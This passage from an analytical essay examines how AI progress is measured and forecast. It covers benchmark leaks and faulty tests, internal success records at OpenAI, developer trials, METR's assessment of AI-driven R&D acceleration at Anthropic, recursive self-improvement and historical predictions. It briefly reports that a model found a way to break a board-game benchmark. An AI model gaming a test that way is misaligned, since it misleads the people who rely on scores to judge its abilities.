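Adding longer programming tasks can raise the 16-hour ceiling, but tasks that require judgement are harder to put on the same scale. A program can check whether code works, while researchers may disagree about whether a proposed test is useful. Tasks that a program can check are also easier to train models on, so the time horizon may be growing faster than the abilities researchers need to choose a problem or judge an argument.

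## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

AI companies mostly measure progress on tasks that a program can check, but employers need work that a colleague or customer will accept. Test scores can therefore rise faster than usefulness, either because a test is faulty or because a sound test leaves out what makes real work difficult.

### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, had both leaked answers and faulty scoring. For each problem, a model reads the description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and a program runs hidden tests on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests. In 49 cases the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct solutions. One, for example, required a function name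 that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

OpenAI picked problems that models failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly but never guessed the hidden requirements would score about 84%.

The same audit found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions. Suppose two models can each solve half of the problems unaided, but the newer one has also memorized the answers to a fifth of them. The older model scores 50%, while the newer one scores 60% because it gets the memorized fifth right and half of the rest. Leaks can also help with faulty problems, since a model that has memorized the original solution can use the name the tests require. Very high scores on an old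 public benchmark are therefore especially suspect.

Models can also exploit a benchmark without having seen the answers. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark. Epoch AI has begun reviewing benchmarks, including those made by other organisations, and marks each as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

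Better scoring would still leave large differences between tests and work. METR acknowledges several, which Witkin quotes in his critique. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks penalise a single mistake. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks depend on one another and that their goals can change halfway through. People may also disagree about whether someone has done a job well.

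In 2026, METR measured part of the difference between test results and real work by showing AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems to the software's maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the tests. A solution can pass the tests and still be badly written or break something they don't cover.

### OpenAI's records of its own work

A company can avoid some of these problems by recording how often its models succeed at its own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave the first detailed figures of this kind. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents, grouped them by the estimated time a person would need, and counted how many had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had to intervene at least once in more than half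 of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the reported success rate quite inaccurate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

OpenAI changed its method for the November update in its *Research acceleration* series, so the earlier and later figures can't be read as one continuous record. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates vary even more by type of work.

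| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. Those for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

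OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. At the success rates in the table, agents would succeed 36% of the time if 20% of their tasks were monitoring training runs and 80% were writing code to run models. If the mix changed to 60% monitoring and 40% code, the overall rate would rise to 57%, even if the agents hadn't improved at either. A shift toward harder tasks within each group would instead hide some of the improvement, and OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks.

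### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam used these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google published for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He then uses the models' ECI scores to project how they would do on METR's test. The projected task lengths are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times his first estimates.

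Naam calculated the minutes from success rates the companies published. For OpenAI, he first raised the success rate to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for errors in the agents' tools. Without that adjustment, his figure would be lower than 16 minutes.

Impossible assignments matter more because Naam chose an 80% success rate. The model in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes on well-defined tasks. If 15% of real assignments are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls to about 10 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to 2 hours and 39 minutes. If more than 20% of assignments are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but nobody knows exactly how large the effect is.

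A factor of about two in the 33-fold gap also comes from projecting METR's results to newer models. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

An hour of human work may also mean different things in the two sources. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, this difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam allows for up to a 10-fold difference and concludes that this isn't enough to explain the gap. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take", so it isn't clear how much of the correction applies.

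Naam acknowledges that METR and the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, had expected benchmark times and real times to differ. In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. It was responding to METR's study of progress at Anthropic, not to Naam. METR cautioned that the study relied on an index of easily verified tasks, which might overstate real gains, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

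### Trials with software developers

Success rates don't measure how much time AI saves, because people also spend time writing instructions, checking results and fixing mistakes. METR measured this in a 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

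The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. So people can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR later called informal estimates by Anthropic's staff very weak evidence, including some staff members' claims that they worked up to 12 times as fast.

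The slowdown doesn't contradict the one-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used. Their tasks took about two hours on average, but they knew the code very well. By METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, an outsider might need 10 to 36 hours for the same work, well beyond the model's horizon. METR also cautions that these developers and projects don't represent most software work, so AI may have sped up many other programmers.

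METR repeated the experiment with later models and reported the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new participants took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers left out tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so this kind of trial may miss the largest gains.

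Saving time on code doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

One explanation is that programmers do much more than write code. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

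1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With coding 2.8 times as fast, releases would become 1.3 times as frequent if coding made up about 36% of the work. In that case even instant coding would make releases only about 1.6 times as frequent, until something also sped up testing, planning and decisions. Another explanation is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. The flat downloads fit that explanation better, though users also have limited time to try new software.

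OpenAI expects the same problem in its own research. As agents take over more tasks, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and limit the overall pace.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor built a wider theory on such bottlenecks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages that move at different speeds: progress in AI methods, product development, the adoption of those products, and the slower process of organisations changing how they work. A laboratory can double a test score in months, while a hospital may need years to check a product, train staff and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

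Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the technology arrived, once owners had rearranged factories around many small motors. The motors had been good enough for this much earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think tests overstate how well products work. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its developer checked it. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. The product itself failed, and faster adoption would have made the problem worse.

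The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much work it does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. People have used AI much more since then, but the same problem remains.

Critics of this view answer that AI may spread faster than electricity did, because it needs no new factory and can operate the software companies already have. AI could also help redesign the work. Adoption was very fast at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

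But OpenAI's figures show that slow adoption isn't the whole explanation. Its researchers have early access to the best models, know how to use them and use them heavily, yet agents still fail on more than half of tasks of two to four hours. At OpenAI, at least, the main remaining problem is what agents can do reliably. Most other organisations have that problem as well as the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

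### Revenue, spending and productivity

Revenue seems to avoid the problem of test design, because customers spend money on whatever they find useful. Lewis considered it the least bad measure of AI's overall importance. In October 2026 Stewart put Anthropic's annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, extended to a full year) at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Six leading Chinese companies earned about $11 billion between them. These sums are too large to come only from curiosity about a new product, so many customers must be getting something they value.

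Revenue is much less useful for comparing capabilities. Anthropic earns about 65 times as much as DeepSeek, but that doesn't mean its models are 65 times as capable. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, so people can use them without paying the developer.

Because AI prices are falling, we can't infer from revenue how fast capability or use is growing unless we also know what customers bought. Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. At that rate, customers who spend three times as much as a year ago can buy about 39 times as much work at last year's level. If they spend a fifth as much, they can still buy more than twice as much work, even though revenue has fallen by 80%.

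Another weakness of spending on agents as evidence of progress is that it measures an input. OpenAI's median researcher spent four times as much on agents in October as in August, but nothing suggests that research went four times as fast. People may start ten agents on a task because each one is cheap.

Asking people what they would give up for AI is more informative. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If everyone on the team is equally productive, six people with agents are worth ten without them, a gain of about 67%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) describes another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. Both choices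 were hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells AI. Still, a 67% gain is easier to believe than a twelvefold one, because respondents had to weigh the agents against keeping their teammates.

Most companies are more hesitant. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that records like Claude Mythos Preview's on METR's test won't by themselves persuade American firms to hand over control. A firm has to know how often the AI fails, whether anyone will notice, and who pays for the damage, and it can't learn these things from a 50% horizon.

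National productivity statistics take even longer to respond. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Adoption can lower measured productivity at first. If a firm takes ten of its hundred employees off their normal jobs to reorganise the business around AI, its output may fall by 10% while it pays the same wages. The new way of working has value, but the statistics don't reflect it until the firm sells more or needs fewer people. Weak productivity growth today is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy, but little evidence that it can't do useful work.

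### Whether the gap is growing

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the tasks AI can complete in real work remain 33 times shorter than those it can complete on benchmarks, and both lengths double every four months, real work will reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. If the length in real work doubles only every eight months, that will take about 40 months, and by then AI will have moved much further ahead on the tests.

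Naam argues that the gap between gains on tests and gains in real work is widening. He finds that between June and October, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. This result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The figures in the table come from applying METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates for March and October, assuming the two groups of tasks are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

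| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents improved at work almost as fast as models have on METR's test, but at 80% they improved far more slowly, as Naam says. The two results differ because October's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. That could happen if a growing share of failures had causes unrelated to task length, such as vague instructions or broken tools.

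The 80% figures are fragile because this calculation extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time six months instead of 19. The 50% horizon would barely have changed. A lower success rate on long tasks makes the curve steeper, which raises the estimated success rate on short ones. This doesn't refute Naam's estimate, because he made his own adjustments, but a change in the tasks people delegate could easily shift the success rate by three percentage points. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing success rates for shorter tasks and keeping the mix of work fixed.

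Other evidence suggests that the gap between tests and real work stays fairly constant for programming. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks by how messy they were, for instance whether they lacked clear feedback or had a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. But even the messiest tasks were tidier than most real projects, so the comparison covers only part of the gap.

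It is harder to tell whether gains on tests carry over to work that requires judgement, for which companies can't train models as easily. For example, it may take a long time to learn whether a research direction was the right choice, as Newsroom America notes. When METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. But we can't tell how fast models are improving from a single result of zero.

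The NanoGPT speedrun gives a little evidence of change over time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress on it, and their apparent gains were random noise. The Decoder reports that the later models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. METR estimates that a person would need roughly 16 hours for each 1%. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be used, though many weren't very original. AI has begun to contribute to at least one open-ended project outside the tests, although success in this project is unusually easy to measure, by timing the training.

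## Whether past rates of progress continue

Even a perfect record of past progress helps a forecaster only if whatever produced it continues. Chess programs improved steadily partly because the computers running them kept getting faster. Progress in language models depends on training compute, methods and researchers' labour. Any of these could grow faster or run out, and AI systems now do some of the research.

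### Compute, methods and labour

The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year in the low estimates and 16-fold to 60-fold a year in the high ones.

The low figure is based on how well models predict text. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months. Their margin of error was 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 5.3 and 1.8 a year.

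The high figures come from benchmarks and measure how much less compute a newer model needs to match the score of an older, larger one. Unlike the low figure, they include improvements in later stages of training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers. But they also include the large compute savings from training a small model on a large model's answers, a method that could not have helped anyone train the large model itself. Companies may also have trained newer models for the benchmark in question. The high figures are therefore better evidence of how fast others catch up than of how fast the most advanced models improve.

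The table combines each estimate with fivefold yearly growth in compute. The last column uses logarithms, so equal multiples count as equal amounts of progress.

| Yearly gain from methods | Combined gain with 5x compute | Share of progress from methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 41% |
| 16x | 80x | 63% |
| 60x | 300x | 72% |

If compute stopped growing but methods kept improving, progress would continue at 41% to 72% of its past pace, depending on the estimate. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

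Labour has no column of its own because researchers contribute mainly by improving methods, and a separate column would count their work twice. A company can increase its research labour by hiring people or by giving work to AI, but people and AI are not yet interchangeable. In its 2026 essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing goals.

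### How the choice of period changes a forecast

METR's time horizons show how much a forecast can depend on which years the forecaster uses. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours. A working month is 167 hours, about 3.4 doublings from 16 hours.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time to one working month | Date, counted from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
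| 2019–2025 | 196.5 days | 22 months | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 15 months | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 10 months | March 2027 |

All three rates come from the same set of measurements. The long period contains more models, but it includes years before companies trained models to reason at length. The short period reflects current methods better, but it contains only a few models, and METR's changes to its tasks affected the measured rate. If training models to reason caused the faster growth, the choice between the rates depends on how much further companies can take that training.

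METR staff have given reasons not to extend these trend lines much past a working month. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, progress will probably speed up once AI automates large parts of AI research, but limits on compute might slow it around 2030. METR also hasn't precisely defined very long horizons. The post compares a working month to a new employee's first project.

The same post also considers an 80% success rate instead of 50%. This delays the date when AI reaches a month-long horizon by a few months if the recent trend continues, or by about a year if the long-run trend holds. The 80% horizon is about two doublings behind the 50% horizon, and each doubling takes more than twice as long on the long-run trend.

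### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that the pace has changed since these trends were measured comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, describes an investigation that lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

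According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the investigators interviewed about 15 staff members and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves. They also had records of training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents.

Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

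The unreleased models mattered to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The internal models continue the steeper line, which makes that harder to argue.

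The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The ECI's estimates of pace have the same weakness.

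METR also considered evidence other than the index and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, and stressed that this share was very uncertain.

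The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2. If the pace rose only to 1.3, AI added 0.24.

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

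In a survey of how people use AI, also published that month, METR (2026) explains that speed can be misleading and distinguishes how much faster people complete tasks from how much more valuable their work becomes. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but may have needed only one chart.

Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, the company's pace may have only doubled. By the formula for partly accelerated work, making 55% of the research process 12 times as fast doubles the overall speed. The other 45% could include waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. Brinsa mentions a researcher who told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now test far more ideas. If most of those ideas fail, progress increases by less than the number of experiments does.

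Records of code give somewhat firmer evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. In one simple model, output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives twice the output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. AI makes it easy to produce long-winded code, so that assumption could well be wrong.

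### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80% share.

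Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies progress faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

Bot Mutiny lists other facts relevant to the report's independence. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

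Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

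The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, according to a document published the day before, the newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. The filing therefore doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's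 own analysis of its pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Catching up, hiring and spending

Anthropic's acceleration may partly reflect a slow start. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

Suppose the best models across all companies improved by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 14 a year afterwards, while Anthropic's improved by 8 and then by 15.2. The rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.4 across all companies and 1.9 at Anthropic. But Anthropic's recent rate is only 9% faster than the overall rate, and most of the difference between the two factors comes from its slower first period. A company that is catching up can also copy ideas that others have already tested, but it loses this advantage once it reaches the front.

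METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would explain the difference. Either way, 1.4 is the safer figure for forecasting AI as a whole. However, METR saw unreleased models only from Anthropic, so 1.4 could be too low if other companies also had stronger unreleased models.

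Anthropic has also been hiring, which one employee told METR was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, relays METR's argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. This is a reasonable argument against a single breakthrough, but it is weaker against hiring, which a company can continue for years.

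Rising spending could also explain a lasting acceleration. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first part of 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. More revenue pays for more staff, data and experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that finding alone does not rule out increases in staff, data or experiments.

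The AI and spending explanations for the current pace overlap, because running thousands of agents costs money. If the pace depends on spending several times as much each year, it will last only as long as spending can keep growing at that rate. If better agents do more research on the same budget, the pace could last longer and even increase.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI that speeds up AI research could produce better AI, which would speed up research further. The strongest form of this feedback, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, is called recursive self-improvement. But the feedback does not necessarily lead to ever faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

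Economists often describe research with a formula of this type:

growth rate = k × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the efficiency of current methods, R is the amount of research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up research. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers. The exponent β sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

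If AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes k × A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ > β and slows down if λ < β.

Suppose twice as much effort makes research 50% faster, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The table shows how long the next doublings take if each requires either 40% or 70% more research than the one before.

| Doubling | 40% more research each time | 70% more research each time |
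|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 11.2 months | 13.6 months |
| Third | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| Fourth | 9.8 months | 17.5 months |

A fairly small difference in how fast problems get harder therefore determines whether the feedback sustains itself. In a July 2026 note listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discuss a paper that models this question.

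METR's estimate that the pace has doubled cannot settle whether the feedback is strong, because progress would also speed up for a while if AI took over the easiest half of research and then stalled on the rest. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to see how the pace changes over several generations of models, and preferably how much compute and staff each generation took.

METR reported seeing no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view had changed several times as it received more information. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

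People have drawn much bolder conclusions from the same report. The writer thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research Claude leads and projected that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That share cannot exceed 100%, though, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest. They may include choosing research goals, where Anthropic found Claude weakest.

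### Reasons to expect slowing

Fivefold yearly growth in training compute cannot last long without enormous amounts of money and electricity. If new chips perform 40% more operations each year for the same cost and power, spending and power use must rise about 3.6-fold a year to sustain that growth. Three years after a training run that costs $1 billion and draws 150 megawatts, its successor would cost about $46 billion and draw 6.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Training for longer or spreading the work over several sites only postpones the problem.

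Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of long tasks, has argued that progress from scaling requires remarkably large increases in compute. Early studies of language models found that the error in predicting text falls with roughly the twentieth root of training compute, so halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If training compute grew fivefold each year, that increase would take between eight and nine years.

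Ord's figure means that companies must keep multiplying their spending to stay on the same trend line. Useful abilities may improve faster than this error falls, because a small drop in it can bring a large gain in what a model can do.

Ord makes a related argument about reasoning models, which get much of their advantage from using more computation for each answer. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Companies could also increase reasoning training cheaply at first, because it began as a small part of the training budget. If it starts at 1% of the budget, making it ten times as large raises the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that makes the total about five and a half times as large. Growth that relied on such increases should slow once reasoning training takes up a large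 part of the budget.

Defenders of continued fast progress can answer that better methods keep reducing these costs, since Epoch AI found that prices fall 13-fold each year. But that finding applies to abilities AI already has, and a company at the frontier must pay for the first model to reach a new level.

Companies or governments could also slow AI deliberately. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. METR was measuring Anthropic's acceleration at the time, so support for slowing down is poor evidence that anyone has slowed down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a follow-up essay in which Amodei said that Anthropic had at many points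 given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Short pauses have little effect on a long forecast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a complete stop of six weeks, less than half a doubling time, delays a forecast date by six weeks. A lasting slowdown matters much more. At half the pace, reaching a time horizon of one working month would take 20 months instead of 10. A slowdown at one company also has little effect on the frontier if its competitors continue.

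### How often technologies break their trends

Arguments about feedback and bottlenecks are hard to settle in advance, so a forecaster may also look at how often other technologies have departed from their trends. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, extended each past trend forward and counted how many years of progress at the earlier rate a new record represented. AI Impacts found no jump in chess as large as ten years of ordinary progress.

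It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The first nuclear weapons increased explosive power per unit of weight by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a short message across the ocean from more than a week to hours. In 1987, researchers discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a far higher temperature than any known before.

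Such jumps are probably rarer than this list suggests, since AI Impacts looked partly at cases that people had proposed as likely examples. Many of them came from a new way of doing something, as when the telegraph replaced ships for carrying messages. Nobody could have predicted the telegraph from a record of ships getting faster. Forecasters who extend a trend in language models assume that nobody will soon replace the current methods with much better ones.

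The acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic is too small to count as such a jump. Two years of progress in one year puts the company one year ahead of its old trend, well short of the ten years that would count as a jump. But if the doubled pace lasted for ten years, the company would end up ten years ahead without any sudden jump, so the rarity of jumps is little reason to expect the old pace to return.

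## How forecasts based on past progress turned out

People have predicted advances in AI since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions. Most predictions about general ability were for decades ahead, but forecasters learned the results of predictions about test scores much sooner because these were usually for only a year or two ahead.

### Simon and other early researchers

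In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. AI had been a field for only about a year, so he had no record of progress to extrapolate from and relied on his judgement.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to check the cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, by itself |
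| A computer will write music that critics value | By the 1990s David Cope's program was writing pieces that some listeners took for Bach, though critics disagreed about their merit |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | This has not happened |

Chess took 40 years instead of ten, and all of the other predictions were too early as well.

In a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions about AI to their original sources. He concluded that the optimism was real but that people often exaggerate it. For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI. In 1970,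 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

Other early forecasts were wrong even when read in context. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would transform science by 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his date back 16 years, expecting a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

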